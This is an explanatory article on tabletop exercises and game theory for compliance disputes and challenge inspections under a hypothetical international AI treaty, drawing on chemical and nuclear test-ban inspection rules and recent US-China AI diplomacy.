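# Tabletop simulations of AI treaty compliance disputes and challenge inspections

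## What an AI treaty dispute involves and how an exercise simulates it

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or game in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to a scenario. Governments, armed forces and companies use these exercises to practise for situations too rare or dangerous to rehearse for real. In exercises about AI treaties, teams play governments that negotiate limits on advanced AI, then watch one another for breaches. Sometimes they demand to inspect one another's data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where developers train and run AI models. A compliance dispute is a disagreement between parties to a treaty over whether one of them has broken it.

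No government has yet had a dispute over compliance with an AI treaty that allows inspections, because no such treaty exists. No one appears to have published an exercise devoted wholly to a contested inspection of an AI site. Organisers have simulated parts of the problem, such as treaty negotiations, races in which teams sign agreements and cheat on them, and crises with ambiguous evidence. The lessons from each exercise depend on which part it simulated, so it helps to understand the full course of a dispute first.

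### From declaration to anomaly

An AI treaty needs to limit something countable, and the usual candidate is computation. Developers train a model by performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a treaty requires a state to declare a training run or forbids the run.

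Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect such a treaty to need protection against unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They compare ten methods of detecting these breaches and group them by how much cooperation they need from the state being monitored. National technical means let a state monitor others without their cooperation. Satellites and signals intelligence are the standard examples, but Wasil and colleagues also include customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the suspected state to grant access. The remaining methods rely on chips that could report their location or any unauthorised use, and some of that hardware still needs development.

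An invented case shows how states might use these methods in a dispute. States A and B have joined a treaty that requires members to declare every large AI data centre and forbids any training run above 10^26 operations. (Wasil and colleagues cite an estimate that this is about ten times the computation used to train the most powerful models of 2024.) Each state first submits a declaration listing its data centres, with the location, power supply and number of chips for each. Other states can then check later evidence against the declaration. Without it, the discovery of a large building with a lot of cooling equipment would not suggest that a state had broken the treaty.

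Some months later, State A's analysts find an anomaly, an observation that does not fit State B's declaration. Satellite images show a site that is not on B's list, with power lines and a cooling plant that could serve a load of about 150 megawatts.

### What 150 megawatts reveals

The analysts can turn the power supply into an estimate of computing capacity. Suppose that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts once they count its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. This is a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Then the site has room for

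150,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 107,000 chips.

Chips rarely run at their advertised speed in training, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose each manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the H100's peak. The whole site then performs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations per second, and it would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ (4.3 × 10^19) ≈ 2.3 million seconds, or about 27 days.

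A wrong guess about the site's hardware changes the estimate. The site needs 54 days if half the racks are empty, but less than 14 if B has newer chips that do twice as many operations for the same electricity.

But all of this concerns only what the site could do. The same 107,000 chips might spend those 27 days answering customers' questions with already trained models, or carrying out four training runs of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, each lasting just under a week. Together, these runs would use as much computation as one forbidden run, but none would cross a threshold. The building might also hold ordinary servers with no AI chips, or draw a tenth of the power its cables could carry.

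Measuring the site more closely could help A rule out a forbidden run, but not confirm one. Wasil and colleagues point out that an observer can estimate the number of operations from the energy reaching a data centre, at least well enough to catch large violations. Running at 150 megawatts for 27 days uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. If grid data showed that the site had used far less, A could more or less rule out a forbidden run on chips of this kind. If the site had used all 97, A would know that enough computation had taken place, but not what it was for.

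A could not conclude much from the absence of an anomaly either. B could evade detection by putting chips underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, building the data centre inside a power plant or spreading the work over several smaller sites, all methods that Wasil and colleagues list. A competent covert programme (AI development hidden in breach of an agreement) might never appear in A's images.

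### From consultation to response

State A usually starts with consultation, asking B, probably in private, to explain the site. B answers that the building is a commercial facility for ordinary computing, so the treaty did not require B to declare it. This may well be true. A can support its suspicion by sharing its evidence, but satellite images would reveal how good A's satellites are, and a report from an insider may lead to that person's imprisonment. A therefore has a reason to withhold some of its evidence, and B has an incentive to dismiss whatever A does present as insufficient.

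If the explanation doesn't convince A, it can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects. In a routine inspection, by contrast, inspectors visit declared sites to check the declaration. Existing treaties differ on who may demand a challenge inspection and who may block one, and the drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between these rules.

The two states then bargain over access. Whether or not B has cheated, it needs to protect its companies' model weights (the learned numbers that define a model), customers' data, and perhaps military work. Managed access refers to negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, meant to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. For example, B might cover its screens, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random and keep the rest shut. The terms "challenge inspection" and "managed access" both come from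 the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons.

Managed access is harder to arrange for computation than for a physical object, such as a barrel of nerve agent, that inspectors can find in a room. A wants to learn what the chips computed, but the records that would show this could also reveal secrets B is entitled to keep. Wasil and colleagues add that the chips would probably have to log their own activity for an inspection to detect an unauthorised training run. If the treaty never required such chips, inspectors could count all the hardware and still only refine the estimate A already had.

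Delay also puts A at a disadvantage. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. In the example, a forbidden run takes 27 days. Two weeks of consultation and two more of argument over which rooms to open would be fast for diplomacy, but by then B could have finished the run and removed the model. A also can't treat the delay as proof of cheating, because an innocent B with slow lawyers would take just as long.

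Suppose B lets inspectors in, and they count 96,000 AI chips and find that the activity logs for the previous six weeks are missing. The inspectors establish these facts, but governments usually decide whether B has broken the treaty. Here B clearly failed to declare an AI data centre, but the forbidden training run remains unproved. One minister in State A could read the missing logs as proof of a covert programme, while another could put them down to the disorganisation found in any large company. Evidence that satisfies A's engineers may not satisfy its legislature.

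The last step is A's response. A might protest, ask for a second visit, impose sanctions, suspend its own obligations or leave the treaty. It might also do nothing, if it values the treaty more than it fears the violation. Wasil and colleagues leave this step almost entirely to future work, including the question of how to make a response proportionate to the breach. The step matters a good deal because A could answer B's suspected training run with a secret run of its own. That would be defection, a breach of an agreement A had accepted, and B's satellites could then detect signs of it.

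### How organisers build an exercise

An exercise's format determines how much of this sequence it can cover. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three formats. In a decision game, which takes one or two hours, a facilitator describes a situation and asks participants what they would do and why. Their answers usually don't change the scenario. A full-scale wargame can run for several days or more than a week, and organisers may spend a year preparing it. A tabletop exercise falls between the two. The players' choices have consequences, but a single facilitator can often keep track of them.

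Organisers first decide on the roles. The dispute over the 150-megawatt site needs at least a team for each state, and the simulation would be poorer without inspectors or the company that owns the building. Gruetzemacher and colleagues run a game about AI races called Intelligence Rising. In its first tabletop version, from 2019, two teams played states and two played multinational technology companies.

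The players then need a way to act in secret. In that version of Intelligence Rising, every team commits to its actions for the turn without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves them all at once. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so a team that uses one for spying has one fewer for diplomacy. A simulated compliance dispute depends heavily on this kind of secrecy, because State B's team must be able to start a covert programme without State A's team finding out, while its declarations, denials and offers of access are public.

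During play, the organisers hand out pieces of new information called injects. State A's team might receive the satellite image at the start, customs records of a large chip shipment an hour later, and a message from someone claiming to be an engineer at the site after lunch. The choice of injects affects the game more than players tend to notice. Most teams would probably lean towards guilt if they received the engineer's message in addition to the satellite image and customs records.

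An exercise also needs adjudication, which means deciding what the players' actions cause. Organisers can leave this to facilitators, written rules or dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe matrix games, which use a table to help weigh an action against the resources a team has put behind it, and white cells, who are people whose explicit role is to adjudicate. A white cell is useful when players might doubt the facilitator's impartiality, which is a serious worry in a game about cheating.

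Adjudication limits what an exercise can prove. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run when a die shows five or six, the exercise provides no evidence about how well real inspections work, because the organisers chose the odds of detection. It may still provide evidence about behaviour, such as whether State B's team offers more access when it knows that the inspectors will probably miss the run.

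Organisers can decide in advance whether B is cheating at the site, let B's team decide, or leave the question open. With either of the first two options, they can check afterwards whether A's team judged correctly. If nobody decides what the chips were doing, the exercise can only show how confident people became and how they acted, which is enough for some purposes.

After the game, players explain in a debrief what they believed and why they acted as they did. An observer can record that State A's team never demanded an inspection, for example, but only the players can report whether they trusted State B's explanation, feared revealing a source, or had noticed that the session was about to end.

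### Which questions a game can answer

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, who researches policy games, sorted them into four types by what the organisers want to learn. The descriptions in the table follow the summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and the questions apply the types to the invented dispute.

| Type of game | What it does | A question it could answer about the 150-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
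| System exploration | Draws out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop | At which step do arms-control and AI experts expect the dispute to break down? |
| Alternative conditions | Compares decisions made under different conditions | Does State A demand an inspection more often when an insider's report accompanies the satellite image? |
| Innovation | Looks for options that depart from the status quo | What form of access could show A enough while protecting B's model weights? |
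| Evaluation | Judges participants' actions against a normative standard | Did the inspectors stay within the agreed limits on access, and did A consult B before accusing it? |

Organisers make a mistake when they build one type of game and draw conclusions that only another type can support. A single afternoon with twelve well-informed people can be a good system exploration game. But if State A's team demands an inspection, that doesn't show how often real governments would do so, or whether the insider's report led to the demand. To test the report's effect, organisers need an alternative-conditions game, which means running the same dispute many times, with and without the report, and with comparable players. An innovation game can produce a clever scheme for managed access that no government would sign. An evaluation game is only as good as the standard it uses, and there is no agreed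 standard for good conduct in an AI inspection.

All four types involve collecting data. Many exercises exist mainly to teach, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues place Intelligence Rising closer to that group. A teaching game can still reveal useful patterns, but its organisers have good reason to make the session vivid, which probably means it contains more crises and cheating than a typical year of treaty implementation would.

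### Exercises between rivals

So far the players have been stand-ins for governments. A proposal from August 2023 suggested that rivals might hold exercises for their own benefit. It came out of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list "collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises" among the measures that could lower the risk of conflict. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) They also list crisis hotlines, incident sharing and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

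Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce hostility and make rivals more predictable to one another. They date from the Cold War, when states set up direct telephone lines and invited foreign observers to manoeuvres that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. Most are voluntary, which Shoker and colleagues see as an advantage because states that would not stake their credibility on a treaty may still accept modest measures they can change or drop, and these can develop into formal rules. They also warn that states dislike arrangements that expose their capabilities.

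A joint exercise on the invented dispute might teach American and Chinese officials, long before any real inspection, how the other side interprets a refusal to admit inspectors. It is less clear what the exercise would reveal about how much access either government would really grant, since officials playing opposite a rival have good reason to conceal this. A session on hidden data centres might even give the other team ideas for hiding their own.

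The two countries have recently taken up some of the measures on the 2023 list. Official talks on AI had lapsed after May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, and in May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue. They met again in Washington in September. Before the summit, American officials had announced plans for an incident line, but it ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

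Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Both questions remain open. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with verification or enforcement, so she classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. This distinction matters for compliance disputes because if State A's analysts found their 150-megawatt site in China or the United States today, they might be able to raise it through the channel, but the other government would have broken no promise by building it.

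On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the two governments have not agreed on a treaty or announced any AI limits that inspectors could check. Their leaders expect to meet again this month at the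 G20 summit in Miami.

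## What game theory predicts about cheating, inspection and false alarms

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. It can show how State A and State B would behave if both calculated perfectly, which gives the organisers of an exercise a baseline for their players' decisions. The first serious attempts to apply game theory to arms control began in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspections, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

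### One round of inspection

In the simplest version, State B either complies with the treaty or violates it, and State A either inspects or doesn't. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. A can detect a violation only by inspecting, and an inspection detects one with probability d. B gains b from an undetected violation and loses c from a detected one. A loses k whenever it inspects and L whenever a violation goes undetected.

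| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A inspects | A gets −k, B gets 0 | A gets −k − (1 − d)L, B gets (1 − d)b − dc |
| A does not inspect | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −L, B gets b |

If inspections are good enough to deter B and cheap enough to be worthwhile for A, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If A always inspects, B complies, so A would do better to stop and save the expense. But once A stops, B violates, and A has a reason to start again. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own), both states choose at random, with particular probabilities.

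To find A's probability, look at B's choice. If A inspects with probability p, it catches a violation with probability pd, so B expects a violation to bring

(1 − pd)b − pdc = b − pd(b + c).

B always violates if this is positive and never does if it is negative. It is willing to mix the two only if the result is exactly zero, the same as it gets from complying. This requires

p = b / (d(b + c)).

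B's probability comes from A's choice in the same way. If B violates with probability q, an inspection saves A the loss L with probability qd. It is worth exactly what it costs when qdL = k, so

q = k / (dL).

For example, if b = 4, c = 6, d = 0.8, k = 1 and L = 20 (invented numbers in arbitrary units), A inspects with probability 4 / (0.8 × 10), or 50%, and B violates with probability 1 / (0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. Over 1,600 rounds, B would violate the treaty about 100 times and A would catch about 40 of those violations.

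Game theory predicts some cheating even when both sides play perfectly, because if B never cheated, A would have no reason to keep paying for inspections.

### Heavier penalties and weaker detection

If the parties double the penalty, raising c from 6 to 12, the inspection rate falls from 50% to about 31%. The violation rate stays at 6.25%, because c doesn't appear in the formula for q. Under the harsher penalty, A inspects less often, to the point where B is exactly as tempted to violate as before. A now catches only 25 of every 100 violations instead of 40.

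Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties, and people only partly conform to it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses an inspection game to study the oversight of AI systems, reports that in laboratory experiments higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. A team in an exercise that cheats less after the organisers announce tougher sanctions is therefore behaving much like the people in those experiments.

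The paradox also rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that punishing B neither benefits A nor costs it anything. Avenhaus's analysis of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport shows what happens when the inspector keeps the fine. In that game the rate of fare-dodging equals the cost of checking a passenger divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves the dodging. (It also implies that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that habitual dodgers learn to recognise the inspectors.)

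A government that catches a treaty violation is more often in the opposite position, because sanctions hurt its own exporters and a public accusation may start a crisis. Suppose A still loses 10 from each violation it catches, compared with 20 from each one it misses. An inspection then saves A only half as much, and B's violation rate doubles to 12.5%. If a heavier penalty on B also hurts A more, raising the penalty could increase cheating.

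The calculation therefore depends heavily on the response to a violation, which remains the least developed part of most verification proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and doesn't specify what response would deter a violator. Judging how much detection is enough requires at least a rough estimate of c.

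There is a minimum, because A can't inspect more than 100% of the time. Setting p to 1 in the formula shows that inspections can deter B only if

d ≥ b / (b + c),

which is 40% with the original numbers. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for arms-control treaties in general. Suppose inspectors detect a violation only 30% of the time. Even if B is certain that they are coming, it expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 by cheating, and so it cheats every time. Here a heavier penalty really does help. With c at 12 the threshold falls to 25%, and inspectors who succeed 30% of the time are good enough. Inspectors at the 150-megawatt site who could count chips but not learn what the chips had computed might well fall below the threshold for a forbidden training run, however often they came.

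### Repeated visits and announced schedules

Real inspectorates can inspect more than once, but usually less often than they would like. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the research institute RAND, modelled this in 1962. In his game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspections and waits for a good time to cheat. An inspection always catches a violation in progress, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected.

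The smallest case has one inspection and two months. If A inspects in the first month, B can cheat in the second without risk, but if A waits, B won't cheat in the second month. A therefore inspects in the first month with a probability of only one third. B cheats in the first month with the same probability, and otherwise cheats in the second only if A has already used its inspection. On average, B gets away with a violation in four cases out of nine, and A catches one in one case out of nine.

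*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises this to a state that may cheat several times for different rewards. Its example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which provides enough for a bomb. A's best schedule is the same however many violations B intends, and whether or not B has already got away with some. This helps A, which normally can't know what happened in a month without an inspection. Under Dresher's assumptions about detection and penalties, if A has three inspections for twelve months, it should use one in the first month with a probability of about 22%. Organisers could give State A's team three inspections for twelve months and see whether it uses them up too early.

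A public commitment changes the prediction more than repetition does. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by announcing a random schedule in advance and sticking to it, which von Stengel calls inspector leadership. In the single-round game, if A commits to a 51% chance of inspection, B expects to lose slightly by cheating, so it complies. A then loses an average of 0.51 per round to inspections, compared with 1.25 in the original equilibrium. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because with c at 12, A would need to announce only a 32% chance of inspection.

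B has to believe that A will keep to its inspection schedule, but once B complies, A can save money by quietly skipping visits. If B suspects this, the game returns to the original equilibrium. Giving the schedule to an international inspectorate with its own budget would probably help, because those deciding whether to send inspectors would no longer be the ones saving the money.

Commitment matters even more when inspections can produce false alarms. In Avenhaus's version of the game, false alarms leave both sides worse off, and steady compliance is not an equilibrium if the two sides move simultaneously. If B were certain to comply, every alarm would be false, and A would prefer not to inspect. But if A always inspects and credibly announces how sensitive its test will be, B complies. A still has to tolerate some false alarms, because a test that never raised one would also never detect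 a violation.

### How two governments read the same alarm

Suppose a test of B's site raises an alarm in 90% of cases where B has carried out a forbidden training run, and in 10% of cases where it hasn't. Two governments receive the alarm. Before it, a friend of B's had put the chance of cheating at 5%, and State A had put it at 30%.

Bayes's rule gives the probability that each government should assign to cheating after the alarm. In 1,000 imagined cases, B's friend expects B to be cheating in 50, and the test raises an alarm in 45 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 95 of the 950 innocent cases, so 45 of the 140 alarms are real, or 32%. For the same 1,000 cases, State A expects 270 real alarms and 70 false ones, which makes 79%, and neither government has made a mistake.

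The same calculation is shorter with odds. An alarm is nine times as likely if B is cheating as if it isn't, so it multiplies anyone's odds by nine. A second alarm from an independent source multiplies them by nine again.

| Evidence | B's friend | State A |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 5% | 30% |
| One alarm | 32% | 79% |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | 97% |
| Two alarms with a partly shared cause | 47% | 88% |
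| Two alarms with a wholly shared cause | 32% | 79% |

The last two rows matter because evidence about data centres is often less independent than it looks. If the first alarm comes from thermal images and the second from electricity records, a factory next door that uses a lot of electricity could set off both. If the second alarm was bound to follow the first whether or not B had cheated, it adds no information, and both governments should keep the estimates they held after the first alarm. In the fourth row, an intermediate case, a second alarm follows a false first alarm half the time and a true one 95% of the time, so it multiplies the odds that B cheated by only 1.9.

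If both governments would support sanctions once cheating seemed more likely than not, they would disagree about sanctions after one alarm but agree after two independent ones. If the two alarms had a partly shared cause, they would still disagree. Their dispute over sanctions could therefore really be about whether two reports came from the same source, which State A might refuse to discuss to protect its intelligence.

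A government could also take its starting probability of cheating from the inspection game. If that probability is 6.25%, one alarm of this quality would raise it to 37.5%, so five in eight alarms would still be false. When deterrence reduces cheating, a larger share of alarms are false.

If the test raises no alarm, State A's estimate should fall from 30% to about 4.5%, slightly below the starting estimate of B's friend. But this assumes that A believes the test would have caught a real violation nine times in ten. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the main addition is an opponent. Unlike a faulty machine in a quality check, State B can choose the way of cheating that the test is worst at detecting. If A thinks that B has done so, a clean result should hardly reassure A.

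Organisers can easily separate these sources of disagreement by asking each team to write down its estimate of the probability of cheating before and after an inject. If the teams' odds change by the same factor, they agree about the evidence and disagree only about B. If the factors differ, the teams disagree about how reliable the evidence is, and a better test or a second source might help.

### When inspections reveal too much

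The models so far treat an inspection as a search for violations that costs the inspecting state some money and, at worst, raises a false alarm about an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this leaves out the main obstacle to arms control, which is that the access needed to verify a state's compliance can also expose its weaknesses. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, and some of them may be spies.

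In their model, State B can arm secretly, and State A can respond by attacking, arming itself or taking some other costly action. The two can avoid these costs through a deal in which B doesn't arm and A offers it better terms on the issues they dispute. B can remain closed, leaving A to rely on its national technical means, or open itself to monitoring. Monitoring makes A more likely to detect arming but may also improve A's prospects in a conflict.

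Monitoring must then make detection likely enough to deter B, and the minimum amount of monitoring needed rises with the temptation to cheat. There is also a maximum, because A must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use the information. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The one-round game roughly illustrates this, though Coe and Vaynman's conditions are more complicated. In that game, A needed at least a 40% chance of detecting a violation. If B can safely allow access that gives A up to a 60% chance, any arrangement between 40% and 60% would satisfy both. But if the technology becomes more valuable and B's gain from cheating rises from 4 to 14, A's minimum rises to 14 / (14 + 6), or 70%. B can still safely allow only 60%, so no level of access would satisfy both, even with better diplomacy.

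Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, even if B were strongly tempted to cheat and A were slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, A would know of a violation at once, so it would be no worse off than if there had been no deal. Until then, both states would have saved the cost of arming.

Iraq is their most detailed example. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in 2002 that the programmes were continuing. The agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because they knew Iraq was good at concealment and so didn't expect to find direct evidence. In Bayesian terms, they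 thought a lack of evidence was about as likely if Iraq was guilty as if it was innocent, so it hardly changed their prior.

The other cases support the same conclusion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they might reveal weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit the construction of large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. These are case studies rather than a statistical test, and governments had other reasons to refuse limits, but the cases cover very different weapons and periods.

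An AI treaty would probably face a severe version of the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections for activities that are quick or that resemble civilian work, and a forbidden training run is both. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) hope that physical inspections and other increased access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't yet exist. They may be right about detection, but the added access moves the treaty closer to the point at which B refuses. Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that the trade-off should be milder when civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports freely on the country. A commercial data centre in an open country fits that description quite well, unless the armed forces rent part of it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses Coe and Vaynman's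 argument as the first of three warnings for AI monitoring.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A can miss a violation but never receives a false alarm, so an innocent B has no reason to fear a false accusation. If B did face that risk, the deal would be worth less to it, and the range of acceptable access would presumably narrow. This simplification limits what the model can contribute to an exercise about ambiguous evidence.

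### Whether states would want restraint at all

An inspection game assumes that both states have already signed a treaty. Several recent papers address the earlier question of whether the United States and China would gain from restraining their AI development, and they reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different payoffs.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. Each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In Root's version, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" made possible by an AI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition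 worse, even though repeated play makes cooperation easier in many games by letting players punish a betrayal later. The outlook improves only when Root includes the cumulative risks of advanced AI, such as misuse, proliferation or systems that pursue the wrong goals, which could create conditions for cooperation.

A small invented example shows how shared risk can do this. The numbers are State A's payoffs, and B's are symmetrical.

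| | Both restrain | A races alone | Both race | A restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone loses 3 if anyone races | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which A prefers racing whether B restrains itself (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0). In the second row, the shared risk means that A does best to restrain itself if B does (3 against 2), but still does best to race if B races (−2 against −3). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

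Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition resembles a stag hunt more than a race. In their analogy, the stag is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as escalating because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, this holds only for a state that is confident its rival will also restrain itself. For restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does, a second racer would have to add much more danger, raising everyone's loss in the example from 3 to more than 4.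 In their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, verification could give each state the confidence it needs to restrain itself.

Inspectors have to deter B from cheating if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt B would rather comply as long as A does, so they mainly have to reassure B that A is complying. Organisers decide which game the players are in when they write the players' objectives, often without saying so. A State B team that wins by reaching advanced AI first is playing something close to a prisoner's dilemma, so its cheating is weak evidence that a government worried about losing control of AI would also cheat.

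Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines when rivals would both join a pause in AI development and keep to it. This requires that monitoring thorough enough to discourage cheating cost each side less than the pause is worth to it. Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. The condition also becomes harder to meet over time, because both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster.

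In Gan's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. After 18.9 months, this catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then takes more resources than cooperation is worth. Halving the resources needed for monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling them rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed pace of AI progress, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the numbers. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. If inspections also exposed military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman expect, the agreement would probably fail sooner.

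## What inspections and rehearsals under other treaties have shown

In the inspection games, State A could inspect whenever it chose, but under a treaty with many members, other governments usually have a say. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless they stop it, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, requires them to approve an inspection first.

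### Who can demand an inspection and who can stop it

*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the convention's rules for challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Stopping an inspection requires the votes of three quarters of all the council's members, or 31 votes.

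Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote within 96 hours to approve an inspection, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to carry it out. Under both treaties, neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

State A gets its chemical inspection unless at least 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it. Absent members count in A's favour, and so does A itself if it has a seat. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 of the 51 council members can block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

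The other rules also differ. Most of the chemical timetable comes from the convention's verification annex, as presented in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence A must offer | The information behind its concern, with no set standard | Data from the treaty's monitoring network or A's national technical means |
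| Council's role | Can stop the inspection within 12 hours | Must approve it within 96 hours |
| Arrival of inspectors | As soon as possible, with at least 12 hours' notice of the site | Within six days of the request, with at least 24 hours' notice |
| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of arriving in the country | Subject to limits B may set to protect secrets |
| Length | 84 hours, unless B agrees to more | 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |
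| Cost of an abusive request | A may have to pay towards the inspection | A may have to pay for preparations, and may lose its right to request inspections or sit on the council |

The difference in the first row would matter a good deal for AI. A message from an engineer at State B's site could support a request for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the test-ban treaty accepts only technical evidence for a request. If an AI treaty copied the test-ban rule, whistleblowers could tell State A where to look, but State A would still need technical evidence to justify an inspection.

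No one has used the test-ban procedure, because the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The chemical convention's procedure has also gone unused, even though that convention entered into force in April 1997.

### An unused right

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that no member had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but had not asked for an inspection. No member appears to have requested one since. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded a challenge inspection instead.

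The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule strongly favours the accuser, so votes in the council are probably not the main obstacle. Tucker's volume describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed several other obstacles. A request might expose a government's intelligence sources or provoke a retaliatory demand. The problem had also grown worse because, after five years without a challenge, nobody could present one as routine. The experts would have liked one or two a year. Some favoured lowering the threshold for a request, but they also thought that an unfounded challenge could do as much damage as having no challenges.

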